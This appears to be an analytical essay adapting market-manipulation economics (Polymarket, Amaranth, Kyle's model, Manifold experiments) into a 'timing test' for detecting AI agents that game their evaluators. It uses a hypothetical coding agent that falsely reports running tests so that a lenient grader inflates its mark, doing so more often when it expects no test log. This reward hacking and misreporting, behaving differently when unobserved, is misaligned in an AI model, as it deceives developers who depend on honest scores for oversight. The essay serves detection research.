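# Inferring an AI agent's manipulative intent from when it acts on malleable evaluation signals

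## The question: doing the task or moving the evaluator

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. Developers score agents' work to decide whether it is good enough to use and to train later versions. An agent can raise its score by doing the task better or by influencing whatever produces the score, for instance by telling a lenient examiner what the examiner wants to hear. A developer cannot tell from the score alone which of these happened.

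One proposal for telling whether an agent is doing the task or moving the evaluator comes from the study of market manipulation. Economists who suspect a trader of moving a price on purpose check whether the trades cluster at moments when the price is easy to move and money depends on it. They have done this with market data, but no published study appears to have fully applied the method to AI agents.

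### A Friday afternoon on Polymarket

Polymarket is a crypto-based exchange where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a given event happens. In early September 2024, Kamala Harris's contract was trading below Donald Trump's in its main market on the US presidential election. The exchange had also listed a side market on its own prices. A contract there paid a dollar if Harris had the higher price in the main market for at least 91 of the 180 minutes between noon and 3 p.m. on Friday 6 September, regardless of who went on to win the election.

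Rajiv Sethi, an economist at Barnard College, gave the fullest account the next day in a newsletter post, *A Failed Attempt at Market Manipulation*. The side contract cost about three cents that morning and rose above 20 cents around noon. One trader spent a little over $11,000 on about 140,000 of these contracts, at an average of eight cents each. Meanwhile, a group of traders bet heavily on Harris and against Trump in the main market, and one of them staked about $2.5 million. If the attempt had succeeded, the side contracts would have paid $140,000, a gain of nearly $130,000 before any losses in the main market.

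The attempt failed, and Trump kept the lead that day, according to Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?*, a trade-press report from the following week. Failing cost little, because traders who buy Harris contracts at a pushed-up price can resell them for roughly what they sold for before the push. Sethi put the group's loss at a few thousand dollars. Protos found a loss of over $52,000 on the public profile of the largest trader, whose account held about $2.9 million. The two figures may not cover the same trades. If one party held both the Harris contracts and the side bet, even the larger loss would have left a profit of more than $70,000 had Harris led for long enough.

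The timing of the purchases revealed the traders' motive. Someone who simply believed that Harris was underpriced would have wanted to buy cheaply, which usually means slowly. That person would also have had no special reason to buy at noon on Friday rather than at nine or on the following Monday, since the main contract paid out on an election two months away. Buying fast enough to push Harris's price above Trump's makes each further contract more expensive, which a believer would want to avoid. Someone holding a side contract would want that price rise, but would have reason to pay for it only between noon and three.

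News at noon could also have led honest buyers to buy. In a follow-up post, *betting on elections*, Sethi suggested a way to check. A sharp price move on one exchange deserves suspicion if there is no matching move on another and nobody can trace it to new information.

An older case shows that the inference is much harder without a window. In 2012 a trader on another exchange placed large bids on Mitt Romney. Researchers thought it conceivable that the trader wanted to make Romney look stronger to help fundraising, morale and turnout. When the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, raised the example in court, Millett (2024), in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, called this theory speculative. A rich and sincere Romney enthusiast might have placed the same bids. Millett's opinion mentions no second contract that paid on Romney's price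 at a particular hour, so there was no way to tell an enthusiast from a manipulator.

The CFTC had cited the Polymarket attempt too, in its *Emergency Motion for Stay Pending Appeal and Immediate Interim Relief* (2024), filed six days after the attempt. The motion quotes Kalshi, the exchange opposing the CFTC in the case, conceding that a trader can always try to manipulate prices over a short period. Later evidence supports this. Polymarket has since launched a contract on the price of Bitcoin over five minutes, and *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that trading in Bitcoin itself now spikes when the contract settles.

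### The terms, with a coding agent

An *evaluation signal* is a number or verdict that represents how well an agent has done, such as a market price, a test score or an examiner's mark. The *evaluator* is the market, person, program or model that produces it. The two evaluators that matter most for AI are graders and reward models. A *grader* is a program or model that scores an agent's finished work. A *reward model* is a learned model whose scores developers use to train another model. If a grader's score is too high, one piece of work gets a mark it did not earn, but an inflated score from a reward model can also teach the agent being trained to repeat the behavior that earned it.

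*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a function that reads dates from a file. The agent submits the code with a short report, and a language model reads both and gives a mark out of ten, with seven as the pass mark. This grader cannot run code, and it gives higher marks when the report sounds confident. If the agent claims in the report that it ran the full test suite and every test passed, the mark rises from six to eight, whether or not it ran anything. If the developer also attaches a log of an independent test run, the grader reads the log and the agent's claim no longer affects the mark.

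The *malleability* of a signal is how far an action of a given size moves it when the action neither improves the work nor adds information. In the example, it is two points without the log and zero with it. Markets also differ in malleability. The statistician Andrew Gelman observes in *Election prediction markets* (2024) that someone who wants to sway voters can afford to move the price when the market holds little money compared with what is at stake in the election.

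*Pivotality* is whether moving the signal would change the outcome that depends on it. Two extra points turn a fail into a pass for work that deserves a six, but work that deserves a three would still fail, and work that deserves an eight would pass without them. On Polymarket, raising Harris's price from far behind Trump's to just behind it would have earned the side-market traders nothing. A signal can therefore be very malleable without giving anyone a reason to manipulate it.

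The *measurement window* is the period or set of observations from which the signal is taken. On 6 September it was three hours long. For the coding agent, it is the submitted code and the report. A boast in a scratch file that the grader never opens falls outside it.

A *push* is an action that moves the signal without doing the task or conveying information. The claim about testing is a push only if it is false, because a true claim gives the grader relevant information, although the mark rises by the same two points either way. The definition depends only on effects, so an agent that misreads its own tool output and sincerely reports a test run that never finished has still pushed the signal, though unintentionally.

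### Trigger, target and nexus

Regulators struggled with market manipulation long before anyone worried about AI graders. In 2010 a CFTC commissioner counted one successful prosecution in 35 years. In *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, Ledgerwood and Carpenter (2012) blamed part of the difficulty on the lack of a common economic account of what a manipulator does, and they proposed one. They start with a trader who deliberately loses money on trades that set a price, which looks foolish in isolation, because that price determines the payoff of the trader's other positions. They divide the scheme into three parts. The *trigger* is the act that moves the price, the *target* is the position that gains, and the *nexus* is the link between them, normally the price itself.

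Their textbook case is Amaranth, a hedge fund that traded natural gas. In early 2006 its trader Brian Hunter bought a large number of futures contracts at relatively high prices, then sold them during the 30 minutes of trading that set the contract's final price. The sales lost money. But Amaranth also held swaps and options that gained when the final price fell, and these were large enough to make the loss worthwhile. Hunter did the same with the next two monthly contracts. The coding agent fits the scheme as well, at least on paper:

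| Part | Polymarket, 2024 | Amaranth, 2006 | Coding agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Heavy buying of Harris contracts | Selling futures in the last 30 minutes | A false claim of testing |
| Nexus | Harris's price in the main market | The final price of the futures | The grader's mark |
| Target | Contracts in the side market | Swaps and options that gain when the price falls | The pass, or the reward in training |

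The framework also indicates when to expect manipulation. *Triggers and Targets* (Ledgerwood, 2011) lists three conditions that help a manipulation succeed: the trigger is cheap, supply and demand respond little to price (so a modest trade moves the price a long way), and the target is large compared with the trigger. For an agent, the corresponding conditions are that pushing the grader takes little effort, the grader is malleable, and a lot depends on the grade.

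The fit is loose in some places that matter for what follows. One is the loss a manipulator takes on the trigger. Ledgerwood and Carpenter infer intent from trading records by looking for a trader who repeatedly passes up better prices for no visible reason. Hunter's trades showed this pattern, but the coding agent leaves no such evidence because it only has to write a false sentence. The closest case in the framework is outright fraud, where, as Ledgerwood notes, someone else bears the loss. Without losses as evidence, an investigator has to rely more on the circumstances in which the agent makes the claim.

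The target is different too. A regulator often cannot find out what positions a trader holds across many exchanges, so Ledgerwood advises first watching the trades that set prices and then looking for the positions. An AI developer already knows the target because it wrote the rule that turns marks into passes or rewards. But knowing the target is weaker evidence of intent in an AI agent's case. A trader who bought 140,000 side contracts chose to buy them, and the purchase is itself a clue to the plan, but every agent that works under a grader stands to gain from a better mark, even if it never considers the grader.

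Ledgerwood defines the trigger as an intentional act. That suits a lawyer who must show that all the elements of an offence are present, but it assumes the intent that a developer is trying to establish. A developer who catches the agent in a false claim has found a push, but doesn't yet know whether it was intentional and therefore a trigger.

### The timing test

The *timing test* compares how much an agent acts when the evaluation signal is malleable with how much it acts when the signal is firm. If the agent acts more when the signal is malleable, and nothing in the task explains the difference, that is evidence that the agent is trying to influence the signal.

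Take two coding agents and give each of them 200 repairs. For half of the repairs the developer tells the agent that the grader will see an independent test log, which the developer produces only after the agent has handed in its work. For the other half the agent learns that there will be no log. Suppose the first agent falsely claims to have tested its code 20 times in each half. The second does so twice when it expects a log and 38 times when it does not. Both have made 40 false claims, perhaps in identical words, and a reviewer who read only those 40 reports would judge the two agents equally unreliable. The first looks careless, or has picked up a stock phrase. It is hard to explain the second agent's record without mentioning what the grader can see. (Whether such a record amounts to intent, in the sense that lawyers or philosophers give the word, is a further matter.)

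A false claim has the same wording whatever caused it, so a single report can't show why the agent made it. The test would provide evidence of the cause by comparing the agent's behavior across conditions.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers evidence similar to the emails and voice recordings that Ledgerwood and Carpenter would like to have, since they think manipulation is very hard to prove from trading data alone. A line in which the agent plans to bluff the grader would be stronger evidence than many observations of when it acts. But an agent may not write down everything that shapes its choice, and a line that mentions the grader may be harmless, since conscientious students also read the marking scheme. The timing test relies on what the agent does, so it can still find evidence of manipulation when the written reasoning contains none.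 However, it needs many runs, and its results describe the agent's general conduct and seldom show whether any one report was manipulative.

Suspicious timing can also suggest that someone traded on advance knowledge, which is a different offence from moving a price. Hours before Nicolás Maduro's capture in January 2026, for example, somebody bet a little over $30,000 on Polymarket that he would lose power in Venezuela, and made more than $400,000. Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov (2026) discuss this bet in *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* and accept that the timing and size of a position will expose some wrongdoing. But they expect many false positives, partly because people who lose bets like to complain that someone rigged them. They think sound detection requires a benchmark of normal trading, which contracts on one-off events rarely provide because each event is different,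 different people can influence it, and trading ends within weeks or months.

The developer of an AI agent is better placed than the regulator to answer this question, because the developer can repeat the situation and vary one thing at a time. A developer can give the same agent the same broken function a hundred times and change only what the agent expects the grader to see. Nobody can rerun 6 September 2024 without the side market to see how much Harris stock the same traders would have bought.

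## Why timing can separate the two motives

The timing test assumes that someone doing the task and someone moving the signal react differently when the signal becomes easier to move. The Polymarket case suggests why they would, since a rising price raises the cost for someone who wants the contracts but benefits someone with a side bet. The small model below makes that argument exact and shows when the two traders are hard to tell apart. It is an illustration and leaves out much of how real markets work.

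### Two buyers and two moments

*Price impact*, the market form of malleability, is the change in price that a trade of a given size causes. Suppose that buying x_t units at time t raises the price by L_t x_t. The price climbs as the order fills, so the buyer overpays by an average of L_t x_t/2 per unit, or L_t x_t²/2 in total. Suppose also that the price later falls back, so the buyer cannot recover this money by reselling. Other trading costs, such as the risk of holding a large position, add k x_t²/2. The order then costs (L_t + k)x_t²/2 more than the units are worth.

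The first trader must buy X units by the end of the day and wants to spend as little as possible. In the cheapest plan, the last unit bought costs the same at every moment, since otherwise the trader could save money by moving a unit from a more expensive moment to a cheaper one. The last unit at time t costs (L_t + k)x_t, so x_t is proportional to 1/(L_t + k), which means this trader buys less when impact is high.

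The second trader is a manipulator, who has no use for the units but holds a side bet that pays B for every unit by which the price rises. An order of x_t brings in B L_t x_t and costs (L_t + k)x_t²/2. The manipulator keeps buying until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives

x_t = B L_t/(L_t + k).

This trader buys more when impact is high.

Let k be 1, and let impact be 1 in the morning and 4 in the evening. If the first trader needs 7 units, the cheapest plan is to buy 5 in the morning and 2 in the evening, at an extra cost of 35. Buying 2 and then 5 would cost 66.50. A manipulator with B = 10 buys 5 in the morning for a profit of 25 and 8 in the evening for a profit of 160. The morning orders are identical, so an observer can identify the manipulator only from the evening orders, and the manipulator can hide that pattern by accepting a smaller profit.

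Both rules have counterparts in published models. In *Optimal execution in a time-varying environment*, Palmari, Lillo and Eisler (2024) studied a trader who must sell a block of shares while the price impact of trades changes over the day. If trades have no lasting effect on the price, their solution reduces to the first trader's rule. They also estimated the impact of trades in Microsoft shares in June 2021 and found that it varied considerably within the day, in a largely predictable way. A market can therefore have both the firm and the malleable moments that the test must compare.

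The nearest counterpart to the manipulator is in *Illiquidity and Derivative Valuation* (Horst and Naujokat, 2009), where traders hold options on a share and can move its price by trading it. In the simplest case, with one risk-neutral trader, the speed of trading is λG/2κ, where λ is the impact, G is what the trader gains per unit of price and κ is the cost of trading quickly. Trading speed is strictly proportional to impact here, a steeper response than in the illustration. It is steeper because Horst and Naujokat let the trader value the shares at what they cost before the charge for speed, as if a patient seller could get that money back, so moving the price costs nothing in itself.

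In *Market impact in a latent order book*, Lemhadri (2018) reviews evidence from shares, futures and options that price impact grows roughly with the square root of the amount traded, so the second half of a large order moves the price less than the first. Replacing the straight line in the illustration with a square root changes the order sizes, but the first trader still buys less as impact rises and the manipulator still buys more.

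### What the manipulator gains

The side bet in the illustration stands for a *cash-settled* contract, a common kind that pays its holder an amount computed from a published price, without delivery of any oil, gas or shares. Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, showed how a trader with no information can profit from one. The trader first takes a position in the futures contract and then trades in the spot market, where people buy and sell the asset itself, to shift the price that settles the contract. Cash settlement had ruled out the older method of buying up the deliverable supply and charging high prices to those who had to deliver it, but Kumar and Seppi's method requires only that the trader can move the settlement price.

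Manipulating a benchmark pays best when the contract market is much larger than the underlying spot market. Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, gives the example of natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel. The price benchmark is based on about 1.4 million units of gas traded per week, while the futures that settle on it often cover more than 75 million units for a single delivery month. In the illustration, a trader with a large futures position has a large B.

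It is less clear whether physical delivery would remove the incentive. Horst and Naujokat conclude that it does for their options, because a trader who raises the price must then buy shares at that higher price. Zhang finds the same outcomes under physical and cash settlement. Either way, an AI agent's reward resembles cash settlement, since the developer computes it from the mark and the agent never has to exchange the mark for working code.

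Zhang's main concern is how to define manipulation when every large trader thinks about price impact. Regulators tend to look for proof that a trader moved a price on purpose, but professional traders manage their price impact routinely, so a rule against intentional impact could cover nearly all strategic trading. Zhang separates three effects of price impact on a trader's behavior. Traders offer to buy and sell less than they would if they could not move the price. They also trade away less of any initial surplus or shortage. And if they hold contracts that settle on the price, they trade to raise the value of those contracts. Zhang would call only the last of these manipulation, and suggests asking whether the trading would still make sense for someone who held no such contracts.

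The same question applies to the illustration. If B is zero, the manipulator buys nothing at either moment, while the first trader still buys 5 and then 2. The evidence from timing is the direction of a trader's response to impact, meaning whether it buys more or less when the impact is larger. Sensitivity to impact alone is no sign of manipulation, because both traders know the impact and plan around it.

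A manipulator can profit without a side bet if price impact changes enough over time. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl consider a trader with no information who buys a quantity and later sells all of it. In their example, the price starts at 10, and each unit traded moves it by 1 in the first two periods and not at all in the third. The trader buys 3 units at 13 and 3 more at 16, then sells all 6 at 16. The purchases cost 87 and the sale brings in 96. Buying q units in each of the first two periods yields an expected profit of q².

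The trader pushes the price up while the market is thin and sells once it is deep. The reverse order fails because price impact then rises over time, so the closing trades move the price more than the opening ones did. Huberman and Stanzl derive a general condition for when such round trips can be profitable. In a market with three trading periods, where each trade's only effect is a permanent shift in price, a round trip cannot make an expected profit as long as impact in the third period is at least a quarter of impact in the second, so a fall from 4 to 1 is just within the limit.

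Their example shows why the timing test must account for the direction of trades. The trader's orders are 3, 3 and 6, and the largest comes when impact is zero, so anyone who ignored direction would conclude that this trader prefers a firm price. But the trader pushes the price by buying, and all the purchases fall in the malleable periods.

Mixed buying and selling does not prove manipulation either. Palmari and colleagues show that if permanent impact falls too quickly during the day, a trader who only wants to sell a block of shares may do best by buying some along the way. Finance theorists also call this price manipulation, although the trader has no side bet and only wants a good price.

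### When the push does not depend on impact

If k is zero, the manipulator's rule reduces to x_t = B L_t/L_t = B, so the manipulator in the example buys 10 units in the morning and 10 in the evening. Higher impact makes each unit more useful for raising the price and more expensive to buy, in the same proportion, so the best order stays the same. The evening order moves the price four times as far as the morning order, but an investigator who compared only order sizes would find no response to impact.

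This can happen in a realistic model. Zhang's spot traders have limited storage for gas, and the less they can store, the more each trade moves the price. In equilibrium, each trader buys an extra 1/(n − 1) units of gas for every contract held, where n is the number of spot traders. This amount doesn't depend on storage capacity, because when capacity is small, the price moves further but storing the extra gas also costs more, and the two effects cancel. It does depend on the number of traders. With 11 traders, each buys one extra unit for every ten contracts, and with 3, one for every two. Having fewer traders also increases price impact, so the timing test could work in Zhang's market if impact varied because traders came and went, but it would fail if impact varied because storage tanks filled up.

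Even when k is positive, the order responds less to impact when impact is already high. With k = 1 and B = 10, raising impact from 1 to 4 increases the order from 5 to 8, but raising impact from 9 to 99 increases the order only from 9 to 9.9. So the test must include moments when the signal is really firm for comparison.

A fixed cost per act restores the pattern. Suppose k is zero again, but each push costs 100 regardless of its size, perhaps because it carries a risk of prosecution. Before that cost, the best push earns B²L_t/2, which is 50 in the morning and 200 in the evening, so the manipulator stays out in the morning and buys 10 units in the evening. Its orders are all the same size, so the evidence is in how often it pushes. An investigator should therefore record when a trader did nothing as well as when it traded.

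An AI agent's costs are structured differently, which mostly helps the test. A false claim of testing takes the same few words however much it changes the mark, so malleability raises the gain from a push without raising its cost. If the cost is only k x_t²/2, the best push is B L_t/k, which is proportional to malleability. An agent that is just doing the task also saves nothing by avoiding malleable moments, so its behavior should stay roughly the same as malleability changes. The two coding agents described earlier show this contrast.

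### A trader who knows something

The first trader had to buy regardless of the price. Many honest traders buy because they think the price is wrong, and they may be easier to mistake for manipulators, since they trade aggressively and the price moves in their favor. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the standard account of how such a trader behaves.

Kyle's simplest market has one round of trading. An insider knows what the asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers see only the total of all orders, and they set the price at the asset's expected value given that total. They therefore raise the price by some amount λ for each unit of net buying. If the insider knows that the asset is worth v and the price starts at p₀, buying x units earns (v − p₀ − λx)x on average. The best order is

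x = (v − p₀)/2λ.

An insider who knows the asset is worth 10 more than its price buys 5 units when λ is 1 and 1.25 units when λ is 4, so the expected profit falls from 25 to 6.25. The manipulator in the illustration also earned 25 when impact was 1, but 160 when it was 4.

So far this supports the test, because the insider, like the trader who needs 7 units, holds back when impact is high. But in Kyle's market, λ depends on the market makers' fear of trading with someone who knows more than they do. In equilibrium, λ is half the typical size of the insider's secret divided by the typical size of the noise traders' orders (both measured as standard deviations). If secrets are typically worth 10 and noise orders come to 5 units, λ is 1.

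Impact can rise to 4 in two ways. Noise trading may fall, with typical orders dropping to 1.25 units. An insider with a secret worth 10 then cuts the order from 5 units to 1.25. Or noise trading may stay the same while secrets become worth four times as much, as they might before a merger announcement. The insider still buys less than before for any given secret, but the typical secret is now worth 40, so the typical order is 40 / (2 × 4) = 5 units, the same as when impact was 1.

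| Buyer | Order when impact is 1 | Order when impact is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader who needs 7 units | 5 | 2 |
| Insider, when noise trading has dried up | 5 | 1.25 |
| Insider, when secrets have grown | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulator with a side bet, k = 1 | 5 | 8 |

The timing test separates manipulators from informed traders best when the price impact of trades varies for reasons unrelated to news, such as the hour of the night or a public holiday. If information drives the variation, the two groups' timing differs less. The difference may disappear in a market where insiders are present only some of the time, because market makers will make the price most sensitive to trades when they think an insider is present.

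Kyle's insider takes the market's depth as given at a single moment. In *Insider Trading, Stochastic Liquidity and Equilibrium Prices*, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012) let the amount of noise trading vary over time. Because a thin market may deepen later, their insider has a further reason to hold back while it is thin, and trades even less than would be best if the market were going to stay thin.

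There is evidence that informed investors do this. US law requires investors who build up a large stake in a company to report it on Schedule 13D. The share price often jumps when they do, so they know something valuable while they are still buying. In *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, Collin-Dufresne and Fos examined the trades these investors later disclosed and found that the usual measures, including estimates of Kyle's λ, showed a more liquid market when the investors bought aggressively. These investors had a strong motive to trade and a real effect on prices, but their timing was the opposite of a manipulator's.

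Manipulators also reduce the price impact they exploit, because they trade without information and so give market makers less to fear from the average order. Kumar and Seppi interpret manipulation as a kind of noise trading that the market itself produces. In their model, competition drives the profit from manipulation to zero as the number of manipulators grows, but the effect on liquidity remains. An investigator who estimated impact from the minutes when the manipulators traded could therefore find it lower than it would have been without them, and might wrongly conclude that they had chosen times when prices were hard to move.

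### Malleable, pivotal and inside the window

In the illustration, the manipulator earns B for every unit of price movement, however small and whenever it occurs. Many outcomes instead depend on a threshold, as with the Polymarket side contract and the coding agent's pass mark. In those cases, pivotality and malleability lead to different predictions.

Suppose the side bet pays a fixed 40 if the manipulator lifts the price by 8, and nothing otherwise. With k = 1 and an impact of 1, the lift takes 8 units and costs 64, so the manipulator leaves the price alone. With an impact of 4, it takes 2 units and costs 10, so the manipulator pushes. If the prize rises to 100, the manipulator pushes in both cases, buying 8 units when the price is firm and 2 when it is malleable. The order shrinks as impact rises, just as an honest buyer's does. For pass-or-fail outcomes, a test based on the size of pushes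 can therefore give the wrong answer, and a test based on their frequency is safer.

The distance to the threshold also matters. With a prize of 40, a push is profitable only if the gap is at most about 6.3 when impact is 1, and at most 16 when impact is 4. A manipulator whose side is already ahead has no reason to push. In the model in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, the manipulator never pushes after the price has moved the right way. Pushes should therefore be common when the outcome is close and rare when either side is well ahead. An honest buyer who wants the asset for its own sake has no reason to care how close some other contract is to paying out.

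The measurement window gives a third prediction, about when pushes start and stop. Let w_t be the share of a price movement at time t that reaches the settlement price. If the illustration's other assumptions hold, the manipulator's order becomes B w_t L_t/(L_t + k), while the honest buyer's rule does not contain w_t. Outside the window w_t is zero, so the manipulator places no order, however thin the market is. Averaging makes w_t small for any brief push, which is why Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract became harder to manipulate after it began to settle on a 60-second average.

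This prediction depends on the price falling back after a push. If the impact lasts, a trader can push long before the window opens and still benefit. In Horst and Naujokat's model, impact is permanent and traders can push at any time before the option expires. Because trading quickly is expensive, they have reason to spread out their purchases, so the absence of a last-minute burst would not rule out manipulation. Where the impact fades, the end of the contract is the time to look for manipulation. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) notes that a dealer left holding options close to expiry may try to move the price of the underlying asset in their favor.

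An investigator who confuses malleability with the window can get the wrong answer. Suppose a market has an impact of 4 at three in the morning and 1 at the afternoon close, and a manipulator holds a side bet that settles on the closing price. If k = 1, B = 10, and overnight price movements disappear by the afternoon, the manipulator buys nothing at night and 5 units at the close. In a comparison of malleable and firm hours, the manipulator would appear to act only when the price is hard to move. To isolate the effect of malleability, the investigator would have to compare thin closes with busy ones at which the outcome was about equally near the threshold.

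## Measuring how easily a signal moves

To compare thin closes with busy ones, an investigator needs a measure of how thin each close was that doesn't depend on the suspect's own trades. Suppose each unit bought raises the price by 1 all day, and an honest trader buys 1 unit at ten, 1 at eleven and 8 at noon. The price rises by 1, 1 and 8. An investigator who treats large price moves as evidence of a malleable market would wrongly conclude that the trader saved the largest order for when the price was easiest to move, and would make the same mistake with anyone whose orders vary in size.

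Dividing the price movement by the amount traded solves the problem here, because the ratio is 1 every time. But if good news lifts the price by another 24 at noon, the ratio is 4, and the market again looks thin when the trader buys most. The ratio can also make the market look firm during a manipulator's biggest pushes. This happens if impact grows with the square root of the order size, as it roughly does in the markets Lemhadri reviewed. An order of 16 units then moves the price only four times as far as an order of 1, so the movement per unit is a quarter as large.

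Traders' choices about when and how to trade distort the figures too. In Collin-Dufresne and Fos's study, markets looked liquid when informed investors were buying. The investors' timing was one reason. In a summary of the study, Fos suggests another, that they often posted an offer to buy and waited for a seller. Data that classify each trade by the side that accepted the other's offer count such a purchase as a sale. Obizhaeva (2012), in *Liquidity Estimates and Selection Bias*, describes a related problem in which traders cancel orders that are becoming expensive, so the orders they complete make markets look more liquid than they are. Obizhaeva avoided this bias by studying portfolio transitions, in which an institution moves assets between managers and has to trade for reasons unrelated to the price that day.

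### Estimating impact from past trades

The usual method is to fit a straight line to price changes against *signed order flow*, which is purchases minus sales over the same period. The slope estimates Kyle's λ, the price change per unit of net buying. *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) estimates λ this way for the contract that paid a dollar if Trump won the 2024 election.

They first inferred the direction of each trade. If the price was higher than in the trade before, they counted a purchase, and if it was lower, a sale. If it had not changed, they kept the previous label. For each hour they then calculated net purchases in millions of dollars and an average price weighted by volume. They converted the price p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a five-cent move means more for a contract at 10 cents than for one at 50. Finally, for each day, they fitted

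change in log-odds = λ × net purchases + error

to the previous 720 hours, or 30 days.

The estimate of λ reached about 0.518 while the market was thin, then fell to about 0.04 and, by October, to about 0.01. Multiplying λ by p(1 − p) converts it to a price change. A net purchase of $1 million would have moved a 50-cent contract by about 13 cents when the market was thin and by a quarter of a cent in October. Most of the fall in λ came once average daily volume stayed above about $1 million.

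Tsang and Yang point out that λ does not identify why a price moved. The highest estimates came in periods of heavy news, when the price would have moved anyway. Their rule for labeling trades may add to the problem, because it infers a trade's direction from the price change. When news lifts the price, the rule labels the next trade a purchase, whoever initiated it, so purchases correlate with rising prices in the regression. A 30-day window is also too coarse for a timing test. The attempt to push Harris's price above Trump's lasted three hours, and a 30-day average cannot show whether the market was thinner at noon than at nine.

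The blockchain that settles Polymarket's trades records which side accepted the other's offer, so researchers don't have to infer a trade's direction. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, compared that record with directions inferred from the exchange's public feed of orders, a different method from Tsang and Yang's. The two agreed only about 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Switching between them reversed the sign of λ in 15 of 25 markets in one week and in 13 of 30 the next. In some noisy markets, the estimate also changed by orders of magnitude depending on how often Dubach sampled the price. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports mostly negative estimates of λ between 2022 and 2026, which, taken literally, would mean that buying lowers the price. It attributes these estimates to prices heading for zero or a dollar near expiry, which distort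 the relationship. An investigator who used such estimates to classify moments as malleable or firm could easily misclassify them.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, show how to keep suspicious episodes out of an estimate of price impact. They searched 173.7 million trades for price moves of at least five percentage points that came with unusually heavy one-sided trading, then removed these episodes and an hour's buffer around them before estimating impact. Of 11,898 contracts, 43% had a detectable positive impact. For the median contract in that group, a five-point move accompanied about $22,000 of net trading. The rest could have had deep markets, or could equally have had too few trades to detect an impact.

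This comes closer to what the timing test needs, but leaving out large moves may discard some moments when the market really was thin. It also keeps the trades of a manipulator who pushes the price by four points. An investigator who knows the suspect's account could remove all of its trades instead. The method also extends a straight line from ordinary trades to large ones. If impact grows with the square root of trade size, a big push would move the price less than the line predicts.

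### Pushing at random

A more direct way to measure malleability is to push the price and see what happens. If researchers randomly choose which markets to push and in which direction, news cannot explain the average difference between the markets.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the largest experiment of this kind on Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users who bet in its own currency, Mana. A dollar bought 100 Mana, and users could convert their winnings only into donations to charity. For each of 817 markets, the researchers chose at random, with equal probability, whether to bet "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bet "no" until it fell by 5, or do nothing. They placed the bets between December 2023 and April 2024, then recorded prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

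The markets were small. The preregistered plan, *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (2023), excluded any market with fewer than ten traders and any in which a five-point move would cost 200 Mana ($2) or more.

A formula sets prices on Manifold, so a trade's immediate price impact can be calculated without a regression. A program holds a stock of "yes" shares and a stock of "no" shares, and in markets that open at 50% it trades so as to keep the product of the two stocks constant. If it holds 1,000 of each, raising the price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 Mana. If it holds 100 of each, the same move costs about 11. The experiment therefore measured instead how much of a five-point push other traders would leave in place.

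They left most of it. The bets opened a gap of about 10 points between the "yes" and "no" groups. It narrowed to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Some kinds of market held on to the push more than others:

| Feature of the market | Gap after a week: high, or yes | Gap after a week: low, or no |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
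| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Total trading so far | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |

Busier markets undid more of the push, as did markets whose traders could look up an outside estimate. However, only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level. The researchers also could not assign these features at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways that affect how much of the push they undo.

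Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars, this time moving prices by 4 points. The gap shrank considerably from its initial 8 points but was still visible six days later. They had chosen a smaller push because a draft of the first paper was circulating, and a string of identical five-point bets might have made traders suspicious. Anyone who measures malleability by pushing runs this risk, since traders who recognize the pushes may respond to them differently.

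*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) had found much shorter effects. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of the two researchers made 11 planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. Which party each trade favored depended on a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in the election markets. On average, half of the effect on prices disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve. Prices took about a day to return in the later trials and when the researcher traded in two linked markets at once.

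Their study also covers attempts by other people to move prices. On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports sold enough contracts on George W. Bush's re-election to cut the price from 54 to 10 in three minutes. The price was back near its old level within the hour. In New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, prices generally returned to their earlier levels within days of a newspaper accusation of manipulation, but an accusation is weak evidence of manipulation.

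The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Rhode and Strumpf traded in election markets with about a thousand active investors, while the markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment had 27 traders each on average. Rhode and Strumpf's eleven trades are also too few to detect a small effect that lasts for weeks. How long a push lasts matters for the timing test because it determines how early a manipulator can act. On the Iowa exchange, most pushes made the day before a measurement window would have faded by the time the window opened, while on Manifold, a push made a month earlier would still have been raising the price.

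### What a reversal shows

*Reversal* is the return of a signal toward its earlier level after a push ends. It suggests that other traders saw no lasting information in the push. Rhode and Strumpf could check this because the Iowa exchange ran two markets on the same election, one that paid according to each party's share of the vote and one that paid on whichever party won the most votes. If a push in one market had persuaded traders that a candidate was gaining support, the price in the other should have moved too, but it barely did. The effect lasted longer when the researcher pushed both markets, as someone with inside information probably would.

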